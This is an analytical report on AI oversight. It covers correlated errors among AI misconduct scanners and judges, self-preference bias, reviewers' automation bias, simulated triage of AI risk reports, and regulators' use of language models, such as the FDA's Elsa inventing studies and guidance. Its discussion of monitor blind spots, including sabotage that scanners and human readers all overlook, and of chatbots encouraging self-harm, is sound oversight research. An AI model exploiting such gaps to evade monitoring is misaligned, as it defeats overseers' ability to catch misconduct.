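An overseer worried about missing misconduct might run a second scanner and read everything that either one flags. If each scanner catches 80% of the transcripts that contain misconduct and their misses are independent, together they miss 4% (20% of 20%). If the second catches only half of what the first missed, together they miss 10%. Their misses then have a correlation of about 0.38, close to the average Kohli measured for errors of all kinds on a different task.

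The second scanner is still useful, but it gives staff a lot more to read. In the earlier batch of 10,000 transcripts with 100 bad ones, it would find 10 more of the bad ones. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the good transcripts, independently of the first scanner, staff would have about 470 more false alarms to read.

Shared errors also spoil the method, borrowed from fish counts, of estimating recall from the overlap between two scanners:

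| | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts found by each scanner | 80 | 80 |
| Found by both | 64 | 70 |
| Found by at least one | 96 | 90 |
| Estimated total (80 × 80 ÷ found by both) | 100 | 91 |
| Estimated number missed | 4 | 1 |
| True number missed | 4 | 10 |

The correlated pair of scanners misses more, but the estimate makes it look better. An overseer that treated agreement between scanners as a sign of quality would choose the worse pair.

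### Judges that prefer their own work

Models also tend to favour text they wrote. This is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may be the best one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, therefore compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken this bias. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, although one would expect an increase, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

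Naming an answer's source can still bias a judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labeling an answer as the judge's own or another model's shifts judgments in both directions. Overseers therefore have reason to remove the names, but this will leave most of the judge's preference for its own work in place.

A judge model's preference for its own outputs can extend to those of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found some favouritism in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models. Self-preference varied a good deal in strength, and OpenAI's GPT-4o showed relatively little.

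All these judges were rating the quality of answers, whereas a scanner looks for misconduct. A model that favours its own prose may still be able to recognise its own cheating, and the experiments don't settle whether it can. If a scanner were more lenient towards models from its own family, that family would appear to cheat less. This matters most when an overseer compares developers using a scanner built on one developer's model, or buys its model from a firm it oversees.

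### How people respond to a model's advice

How often human reviewers catch a model's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually written the figures and planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of numbers that broke the written rules on what to count. Reviewing transcripts is often more like applying those rules than spotting a typing error, because the reader has to decide whether an action was allowed.

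Half the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so overall accuracy barely changed. For an overseer, this means that requiring extra work to disagree with the model will discourage disagreement. Neither a cash bonus for the most accurate workers nor starting workers off with three wrong suggestions had a clear effect. Workers who had expressed more sceptical views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors.

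Every worker in that experiment saw a suggestion, so the results can't show how many errors they would have missed without one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* includes a group who worked without AI advice. Participants sorted images by their mix of dark and light cells, and on one type of image the AI gave wrong advice. People who saw the advice got 35% of those images wrong, while people working alone got 4% wrong. Warning people that the AI could err only reduced the error rate to 32%. The warning helped more after the AI was removed, when the error rate was 15% for people who had been warned, 24% for people who had seen the advice without a warning, and 6% for people who had never seen the advice.

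Professionals doing familiar work usually do better than this, though not always. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above a threshold. In another 29, good advice led them to correct a wrong judgment. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

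A low rate of harm may only mean that the AI was seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so about one wrong prediction in ten did harm. People who rely on a scanner that misses a fifth of misconduct have many more chances to be misled.

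*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have taught the radiologists to trust the system, although a similar run of good suggestions had no such effect on Beck and colleagues' workers.

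*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Government testers reading transcripts are more like those experts than like online workers with no stake in the result.

Reviewers can also trust a model too little. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers of AI-generated video advertisements rejected 153 of the 187 pronunciation problems that a model had flagged, and they may well have been right. Reviewers in the scanner example should reject 86% of flags, but the danger is that they start rejecting flags out of habit. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and gained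 nothing from them on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, which is the same mistake as counting two correlated judges as two full votes.

### Whether an unflagged item gets less attention

The closest test comes from breast screening, where a scan without a mark is in effect an unflagged item. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced readers examine 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these without the AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) on these cases with the AI, at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without it.

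Readers always did the round with the AI second, so something else may have changed between the two rounds. With the AI, they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, up from 21% without it. They could also have caught fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women because they had become more reluctant to recall anyone. The drop in fixations is a sign of lower attention, but it is small compared with the fall in cancers found.

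Other studies show that attention can shift without a loss of accuracy. Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read scans from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that with AI support they looked longer at the suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports that their accuracy rose. This shift helps when the AI marks the right places. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, readers of video from a swallowed camera found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with AI, up from 86.4% without it. But they recorded no lesions that the AI had not flagged, so in this study the readers added nothing to the AI's recall.

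Bad transcripts are even harder to catch in the unflagged pile because they are rarer there. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, in a comment published by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people searching images are more likely to miss a target the rarer it is. In the example batch, 1% of all transcripts are bad, but only 0.2% of the unflagged ones are. The people who read the random sample are therefore looking for very rare transcripts in a pile they know a model has passed.

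People who read transcripts may find the same cases hard as the AI scanner did. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines what would happen if an AI closed some mammograms without human review. The AI would have closed 223 cases of cancer, 82 of which radiologists had also missed in ordinary practice. If transcript readers also missed 37% of the bad transcripts in a random sample of unflagged ones, they would find only about 63% of them. An overseer can test its readers by planting known bad transcripts in the sample, and it can hide the scanner's verdict from the readers.

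None of these experiments used agent transcripts. An "unflagged" label could have a larger effect on people reviewing transcripts than on radiologists, because a radiologist reads a scan in about half a minute, while a long transcript takes most of an hour to read and is much easier to skim.

### Different developers, human labels and statistical checks

Using judges from different developers makes their errors somewhat less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By Kohli's formula, a pair of judges is equivalent to about 1.45 independent judges in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

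But the developer's name doesn't reliably predict whether two models will make the same errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's errors on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74. Some shared error is expected in forecasting because no one predicts surprising events well, but the correlation among human forecasters is usually only 0.1 to 0.3. Models from the same two developers can therefore be nearly independent judges for one job but nearly redundant for another. An overseer has to measure the correlation on its own transcripts, which requires knowing which transcripts are bad.

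Checking an AI judge's accuracy requires human labels. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates against known answers for every combination of judge and evaluated model, because a judge that is accurate about one developer's models may overrate another's. Combining judges' votes in more sophisticated ways is a poor substitute for this checking. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, along with other established methods, and closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and truly independent judges. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit is likely to apply to overseers, since they will often be testing models newer than their scanners.

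AISI has proposed a way to get more out of the labels. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit a statistical model that splits each score into parts:

score = average + grader effect + model effect + grader–model effect

The grader effect measures a grader's general strictness, and the model effect measures how good the evaluated model is. The last term measures whether a grader treats a particular model differently from what the other terms would predict. The method estimates these effects on an underlying scale, which it converts to the actual marks, and gives a range of uncertainty for every effect.

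An example with two graders, A and B, each built on one of the two models under test, shows why the last term is useful. Grader A scores its own model two points above B's, while grader B scores A's model only one point above its own. The one-point difference can't come from one grader being stricter overall, because that would lower both models' scores equally. It could mean that grader A favours its own model or that grader B favours its own. Researchers can find out which by having human graders score the same answers.

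The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data, so it shows that the method can detect a known kind of bias, but not how biased real graders are. Adapting it to scanners would require enough confirmed bad transcripts from each evaluated model, and these are scarce. The method also works by comparing graders with one another, so if two scanners and the human readers all overlook the same kind of sabotage, their scores will agree and the grader–model effect will be zero.

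## A simulated supervisor with more AI risk reports than it can read

Even a triage model that made no mistakes would change what an overseer learns, because people who send in reports notice whether anyone acts on them. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a supervisor with this problem. The supervisor receives reports of risks from general-purpose AI models and can handle about half the work those reports create. Gómez and Fernández Llorca work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

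### Four ways to work through an inbox

The simulated reports come from three sources. In an average month the wider community sends 25, crowdsourced testing (many people trying to make a model misbehave) produces 12, and experts send 5. Each report has a cost in staff effort, an accessibility a, which is roughly how easily people can run into the problem or exploit it, and a potential damage d. The supervisor combines the last two into a score:

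priority = log(1 + a × d)

The natural logarithm compresses large values. If a × d rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the priority rises only from 4.6 to 6.9.

Cebrian and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times under each of four policies:

| Policy | What the supervisor processes | Mean potential damage of processed reports |
|---|---|---|
| First come | Reports in order of arrival | 181 |
| Random | Reports chosen by lot | 205 |
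| Priority | Reports with the highest scores | 559 |
| Priority with diversity | High-scoring reports, spread across types of risk | 458 |

Reports processed under the priority policy carry, on average, about three times the potential damage of those processed in order of arrival. Some of this gain is automatic, because the supervisor selects on a score that includes damage and the researchers then measure damage. The size of the gain depends on how much the reports differ, which the researchers decided when they built the simulation.

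The paper assumes that experts report more serious problems, but it gives two versions of this assumption. The main text sets the scale of damage at 100 for community reports, 200 for crowdsourced ones and 500 for expert ones, while a table of parameters lists 100, 150 and 250. If these are averages, a typical month's 42 reports would average 176 under the first version and 132 under the second. The first-come policy ignores a report's contents, so its result should be close to the average of all incoming reports. That result is 181, which fits the first version much better and suggests that the simulated experts report problems five times as damaging as the community's.

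Suppose all three sources reported equally grave problems on average, every report took the same resources to process, and damage followed an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. By a rough calculation, processing the gravest half would then raise the average damage per processed report by a factor of 1.7. The simulated gain over first-come, first-served processing is a factor of 3.1, so a good part of it may come from the assumption about experts.

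That assumption is reasonable for some risks, since a member of the public is unlikely to discover that a model can help design a pathogen, but it looks wrong for others. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes news reports about people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, sometimes over thousands of messages. Lawsuits followed, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. Relatives and journalists can expose harms like these without expert testing, and a supervisor that expected little from the public would get to them late.

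The simulated supervisor knows each report's accessibility and damage before choosing what to process. A real overseer would have to estimate both from a first look, or have a triage model estimate them, and some estimates would be wrong. The figure of 559 is therefore closer to a best case than a prediction.

### Highest score or most score for the effort

The priority policy hides a choice about costs, which two made-up reports bring out:

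| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility (a) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Potential damage (d) | 150 | 1,500 |
| a × d | 105 | 450 |
| Priority | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Cost | 4.5 | 20 |
| Priority per unit of cost | 1.04 | 0.31 |

The paper's stated goal is to process the set of reports with the highest total priority that fits within the budget. With 20 units of effort left, the supervisor could process four reports like A, for a total priority of 18.7, or B alone, for 6.1. A supervisor that sorts by score would process B first, but to meet the stated goal it should process the four reports like A instead.

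This isn't clearly the better decision. The four smaller reports have a combined a × d of 420, slightly less than B's 450, and a combined potential damage of 600 against B's 1,500. Their total score is so much higher only because of the logarithm. The logarithm doesn't change how a supervisor ranks individual reports, because a report with a larger a × d always has a larger logarithm, but when the supervisor adds scores together, it makes several moderate problems count for far more than one grave problem. An overseer that adopted this formula with the stated goal could spend its time on moderate reports that take little effort to review while serious ones that take more effort waited.

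The paper's text doesn't make clear which version the simulation ran, but the results suggest that it sorted reports by score. Processed reports had an average cost of 11.18 under the priority policy and 8.17 under random selection. A supervisor trying to maximise total priority within its budget would favour low-cost reports, which should have lowered the average cost.

Accounting for effort also reduces the priority policy's advantage over random selection, from a factor of 2.7 to 2.0. Dividing mean damage by mean effort gives about 50 units of damage per unit of effort under priority and 25 under random selection. Even a factor of 2.0 is suspiciously high. If random selection reflects the average report, a supervisor that spent half the effort needed for all the reports, and handled twice the average damage per unit of effort, would deal with nearly all the damage. One possible explanation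 is that the priority policy left part of its budget unspent.

### When ignored reporters give up

Cebrian and colleagues then let the supervisor's choices affect later reports. Sources report less when the supervisor ignores them, and neglected risks return. Under the priority policy, the supervisor gives most of its attention to the experts, so the community is the source most likely to stop reporting.

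Invented rates can illustrate how quickly this could happen. Suppose the supervisor processes 90% of expert reports but only 20% of community reports, and the number of reports from each source falls each month by a tenth of the percentage ignored. Expert reports then fall by 1% a month and community reports by 8%. After a year, the experts still send more than 4 reports a month, while the community sends about 9 instead of 25. In the supervisor's files, the problems the public complains about seem to have shrunk by more than 60%, although staff looked into only a fifth of the complaints.

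The return of neglected risks works in the opposite direction, since more harm gives people more to report. The two effects can cancel out. If harm doubles while half as many of the people affected bother to report it, the inbox looks the same as before. Mengesha and colleagues make a related point about all counts of AI incidents, which mix together three quantities:

reports = use of the system × harm per use × share of harm that people report

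An overseer that sees only the left-hand side can't tell which of the three has changed. The loop resembles the one in which past audits supply the training data for the next audit score, but this one depends on people's willingness to write in, and retraining the triage model can't recover complaints they never sent.

The simulation assumes this feedback rather than measuring it, so we don't know how fast or large the effect would be in real life. Volunteer reporting is plausibly fragile. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news reports, it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. If a few dozen of these people lost interest, submissions could drop sharply regardless of what AI systems were doing. But the database has no power to act on what they send. People who complain to a regulator expect more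 and may be more discouraged by silence.

The paper's diversity policy is a partial answer because it guarantees some attention to every type of risk, but its mean damage is 18% lower than the pure priority policy's. A small lottery might lower the mean by less. If the supervisor chose one report in ten at random and the rest by priority, the mean damage would be about 524, judging by the published averages. Each source would get random places in proportion to how many reports it sends, so most would go to the community. The lottery would do less for rare types of risk, which the diversity policy deliberately protects. Replying to people whose reports staff had not investigated might also keep some of them reporting, though a form letter may not persuade many.

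### The check on ChatGPT conversations

To test whether their results hold outside the simulation, Cebrian and colleagues used 152,296 toxic conversations with ChatGPT. These come from *WildChat*, a collection of about a million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered by offering people free access in return for permission to publish their chats. Each conversation's severity is its score from Detoxify, a model that rates how toxic a text is.

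This makes the check partly circular, because a policy that selects conversations for high toxicity scores will process high-scoring conversations whether or not the scores reflect harm. Real chats can show how widely the scores vary and therefore how much sorting changes the average score. To show that sorting finds the most harmful conversations, the researchers would need a measure of harm independent of the sorting tool, such as people's judgments of a random sample.

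Detoxify would probably do badly on such a test. Its training data come from public competitions to classify toxic online comments, according to Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* page, and people write to chatbots differently. A request for something harmful can be polite. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled thousands of real messages to a chatbot to test several detectors. A model trained on data from the same competitions caught only 19% of the toxic messages, and less than 5% of those that tried to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules. Cebrian and colleagues cite this work in support of their severity score, but it counts more against the score than for it. Lin and colleagues didn't test Detoxify itself, and with a low enough cut-off it would catch more. Their results also suggest a remedy, since the same kind of model caught 69% after training on chatbot messages.

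Zhao and colleagues ran two detectors on their collection, and the two often disagreed. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' messages and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers looked at messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic. Detoxify caught about 62% of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, and OpenAI's tool caught about 46% of those that Detoxify flagged. These percentages are rough estimates of each tool's recall and are probably too high. *ShareChat* (2025) also found that the two tools differed substantially on a newer set of conversations.

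Toxicity is a poor measure of the damage that an AI supervisor worries about. Of the users' messages that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat, 88.5% were sexual. A supervisor that used these scores to decide what to read would mostly see sexual messages, while a polite request for help breaking into a hospital's network might score close to zero.

No one reported these conversations to a supervisor, either. The researchers collected them automatically, so the data can't test the paper's most interesting claim, that people stop reporting when nobody answers.

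### Whether the flood of reports has arrived

Cebrian and colleagues expect reports to outgrow supervisors' capacity, based on a forecast that starts from the OECD's counts of AI incidents in the news. Those counts have since risen a lot. In 2025 the OECD's tracker added about 330 entries a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed roughly 19,273 entries on about 21 November 2026 and about 19,565 eleven days later, a rate of some 800 a month. If a supervisor's workload grew as fast, one that could handle half its reports in 2025 could now handle about a fifth without new staff.

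Smaller counts have also grown. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 109 new entries in the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026, or about 36 a month. Human editors decide what that database includes.

The OECD's monthly figure is more than twenty times as high as that, largely because of how its tracker works. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a small language model first discards news events that seem unrelated, and a larger one then sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could cause harm. The count is therefore the output of AI triage, and the methodology gives no figure for how many real incidents the first filter discards. It gives the daily yield as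 around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another.

The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match. This has changed the data series behind the forecast, so some of the apparent growth may come from the new method.

Many entries would require no action from a supervisor. In late 2026 the tracker's hazards included Elon Musk warning that AI could wipe out humanity and Google choosing a rocket to launch computing satellites. Others are duplicates. The tracker collects articles about an event for only four days, so a later article on the same event may become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained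 for 2024 and three for 2025.

Part of the increase in reported incidents may also reflect growing press coverage of AI, since the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining attention while others fade. A fading theme could mean less harm or only less interest. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to separate the two by using internet search trends to measure public attention. It also corrects for the days or months that can pass between an event and its report.

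News counts can misrepresent both the scale of a harm and whether it is getting worse. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's figures for its own users to the whole industry. But even if they were ten times too high, the individual cases in the OECD's tracker would be a tiny fraction of the total. A supervisor would learn more about this kind of harm from the companies' own data than from a better way of sorting incident reports.

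News stories also differ from the reports a supervisor receives. The legal duties to report incidents are narrow, and Mengesha and colleagues doubt that current or planned rules will add much to the public record. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. The figures needed to test the forecast, how many reports reach supervisors and how many they can handle, are therefore not public.

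## Drug, device and bank supervisors that use language models to set priorities

Most staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have used a language model called Elsa, and the agency has said since the launch that the tool helps it choose which sites to inspect. The FDA does not appear to have published any test of how well Elsa does this. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, have published and tested a procedure that picks out the passages of a bank's documents that a supervisor should read first, but no supervisor appears to have adopted it.

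### What the FDA has said about Elsa

In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant for reading, writing and summarising documents. The agency said staff were already using it to review plans for clinical trials, shorten scientific evaluations and identify "high-priority inspection targets", but did not explain how they used it to identify those targets. *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, made a similar claim in a video. Some FDA staff told STAT News that the launch was "rushed" and that the agency was exaggerating what the tool could do.

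A language model could help choose inspection targets by summarising a site's history for the person who plans inspections, or by giving every site a score. A summary leaves the choice to the planner, although what it omits can influence that choice. If Elsa produces scores that set the order of visits, it is a triage model in the full sense. The FDA has not made clear which way its staff use it.

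In December 2025 the FDA gave all staff optional agentic tools. The suggested uses included product reviews before sale, monitoring afterwards, and inspections. In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began to connect it to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's collections of applications and submissions. Before that, staff uploaded documents to each chat themselves.

The FDA has adopted AI quickly. It said in December 2025 that more than 70% of its staff used Elsa. In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that over 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites a Bipartisan Policy Center figure that the number of AI uses the FDA reports rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. But staff who use Elsa only to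 summarise meetings also count as users. In July 2025 Makary said that most staff were using it for such organisational work, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*.

A separate FDA tool is closer to what an AI overseer might want for incident reports. Drug makers send the agency field alert reports (FARs) about quality problems in distributed products. *AI Tool for Risk-based FAR Review & Decision Support*, an entry in the AI inventory of the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), describes software that classifies these reports by risk for human reviewers. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that only two of the inventory's nearly 450 entries are in the category that requires stricter risk management. The department therefore exempts almost all its tools from those requirements, including most of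 those that help decide what people examine.

### Which sites get a one-day inspection

In April 2026 the FDA began a pilot of one-day inspections, which use the model's output to set the depth of a review. The FDA says it selects sites by product type, past inspection results and "operational characteristics", and leaves out higher-risk and more complex sites. Inspectors can stay longer if they find something serious. By late April they had completed about 46 of these inspections, most of which found nothing that required action.

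The FDA didn't mention AI in that announcement. The claim comes from Makary, who told a conference the same day that the visits were for "low-risk facilities that our AI is identifying as low risk". Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out 1-day assessment pilot in bid to refocus inspection resources* cites Bloomberg Law for the remark. Makary left office within days. Other officials at the conference said humans remained in the lead and AI was not making regulatory decisions. Both accounts could be true if software proposes the sites and staff approve them, but the FDA has not described an approval step.

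Lawyers and consultants have filled in some of the gaps. Richardson and Snow (2026), in *One Day at a Time*, and the FDA Group, in *The FDA's One-Day Inspection Pilot Is Already Running*, say that the FDA has not disclosed the tool, its inputs or its cut-off, and they mark some of their own accounts as speculation. A few of their statements still go further than the FDA's.

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
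|---|---|---|
| Product type, past results and operations determine selection | FDA | Official announcement, without weights or a cut-off |
| AI identifies the low-risk sites | Makary | Remark at a conference |
| Elsa produces the risk scores | Nobody at the FDA, though the timing suggests it | Richardson and Snow call the link unclear |
| A mismatch between a site's registered and actual operations affects selection | Richardson and Snow; The FDA Group | The FDA listed such mismatches among the findings that could guide later visits |
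| The AI improves with every visit | Richardson and Snow | The FDA plans to use the results in its "risk models" and doesn't say whether these are AI |

Some commentators disagree about facts as basic as who built Elsa. A column in Cell & Gene (2026) says that the FDA developed it in-house, while *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026) says that the consulting firm Deloitte built it. Companies that use such advice to prepare for inspections may have a wrong picture of the system the FDA uses.

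Keeping the criteria secret prevents companies from adjusting to the score, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the score works.

The 46 visits provide little evidence about whether the sites were low-risk. Suppose one in ten sites had a serious problem and a one-day visit finds half of such problems. Inspectors would have found about two, and the FDA could still correctly report that most visits found nothing. Even if all 46 visits had found nothing, and the FDA had chosen the sites at random from those it considered low-risk, the result would show only, with 95% confidence, that one-day visits would find problems at no more than about 6% of such sites. But inspectors extended some visits because of what they found. The pilot was also tiny compared with the more than 17,000 inspections the FDA carried out in fiscal 2025 (FDA, 2026).

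Still, the FDA could use a pilot like this to measure what its model misses. Visiting sites that a model has rated low-risk is much like reading transcripts that a model didn't flag. If the FDA chose some of these sites at random and fully inspected a few of them, it would learn how often the rating is wrong and how much a one-day visit overlooks. The FDA is developing a measure called the escalation rate, which is how often a short visit turns into a longer one, but this can't capture problems that nobody notices in a day.

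The greater danger is a feedback loop. A short visit is more likely to produce a clean record because inspectors have less time to find anything. If that record lowers the site's risk score, the site gets another short visit. The FDA says one-day visits supplement full inspections, which would limit the problem. But Makary argued that short visits let inspectors cover more sites and save longer inspections for riskier ones. An agency short of inspectors will be tempted to let short visits replace full inspections at sites with good scores.

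### Invented studies and reviews of AI devices

Elsa's best-known failures involve writing rather than ranking. NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025) reported that three FDA employees told CNN in July 2025 that Elsa cited nonexistent studies. It also reported that Elsa could not open many of the documents reviewers needed. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quoted one source as saying that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable". A reviewer told NOTUS that Elsa had also made up FDA guidance so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for it.

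Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. He accepted that Elsa could invent things but said other language models did too. The FDA said CNN had mischaracterised information the agency provided (Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports both responses). The complaints are anonymous and concern a version more than a year old, so they don't show how often Elsa makes errors today.

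A ranking needs different checks from a summary. A reviewer can catch an invented study in a summary by looking it up. If a model wrongly rates a factory as low-risk, staff have no citation to check, and the mistake may stay hidden until an inspection or until a product harms someone. The FDA says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs and analysis, and the use of its output. But fully checking a model's choice of inspection targets would require visiting sites it rated low-risk, which would defeat the purpose of using it to save visits.

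Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* describes REN Bench, an internal FDA system that automatically checks language models' outputs against the agency's own data. It may be good at catching faulty summaries. But if it were used to test how models choose inspection targets, the FDA's own inspection data would have the selective-labels problem. Turow also notes that the FDA had publicly denied using AI for enforcement communications, yet officials at the May conference acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about drug advertising. The agency's general statements therefore don't establish how it uses AI in a particular task.

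FDA reviewers probably already use Elsa on products that contain AI. The FDA (2026) says companies are adopting AI in nearly all the product areas it regulates, and HALO contains submissions from every FDA centre, including the one for medical devices. In March 2026, Scott (2026) reported in *Recon* that the agency had given "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review, to an AI chatbot for surgery patients. In *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, Athni (2026) describes how a reviewer of a new implant could use Elsa to search past submissions, clinical evidence and injury reports at once. This example is hypothetical, and the FDA does not appear to have described using Elsa to review a particular AI device.

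In that setting, a summary can work like triage because it affects which parts of a long file the reviewer reads closely. Steven Musser, a senior FDA food official, said at the conference that AI may report that 100 papers call a substance dangerous and three do not, without accounting for whether the three are better studies. The same could happen if the developer of an AI device submits many weak tests and one strong test with a worrying result. If the device and Elsa use related models, they may also miss the same problems.

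### Comparing a bank's documents with the rules

Bank supervisors have a more precise task for a language model. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses. Some of it can be Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which have no repayment date. If the bank is in serious trouble, these bonds can lose their entire value or turn into shares. The capital rules specify when this must be possible, and the bond's prospectus contains the actual terms. A difference of a few words between the rules and the prospectus can matter a great deal in a crisis.

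Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026), in *Supervisory screening with large language models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro the rules, a prospectus and a standard prompt. The model finds passages in the two texts that deal with the same requirement, quotes them and assigns any difference to one of five types:

- Narrowing: the prospectus adds a condition, so the provision applies in fewer cases.
- Expansion: the prospectus makes the provision apply in more cases.
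- Omission: the prospectus leaves something out.
- Ambiguity: the wording has more than one reasonable reading.
- Contradiction: the two texts can't both be followed.

In one case, the prospectus gave the rule's one-month limit for a write-down but omitted its requirement to act without delay. A difference like this isn't necessarily a breach, and experts would decide whether it matters. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, the researchers ran each comparison five times in separate sessions. They merged equivalent findings and ranked them by how many runs they appeared in.

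They applied the procedure to AT1 bonds from ten large European banks. The model returned 576 findings, which merged into 193 distinct ones.

| Number of runs in which a finding appeared | Distinct findings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 34 |
| 5 | 45 |

The researchers kept the 79 that appeared in at least four runs. About two-thirds of them concerned the triggers for imposing losses, the part of the contract a supervisor would most want to get right. But they do not report any expert assessment of the 79, so the procedure's precision is unknown.

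The cut-off removes many differences that the model notices only some of the time. If it notices a particular difference with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that the difference survives is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A difference that the model notices nine times in ten has a 92% chance of meeting a cut-off of four runs out of five. One that it notices half the time has only a 19% chance, although there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five runs finds it. Recurrence measures how easily the model notices a difference, and a subtle clause may matter more than an obvious one. *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*, by Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, includes among its examples some differences that did not meet the cut-off.

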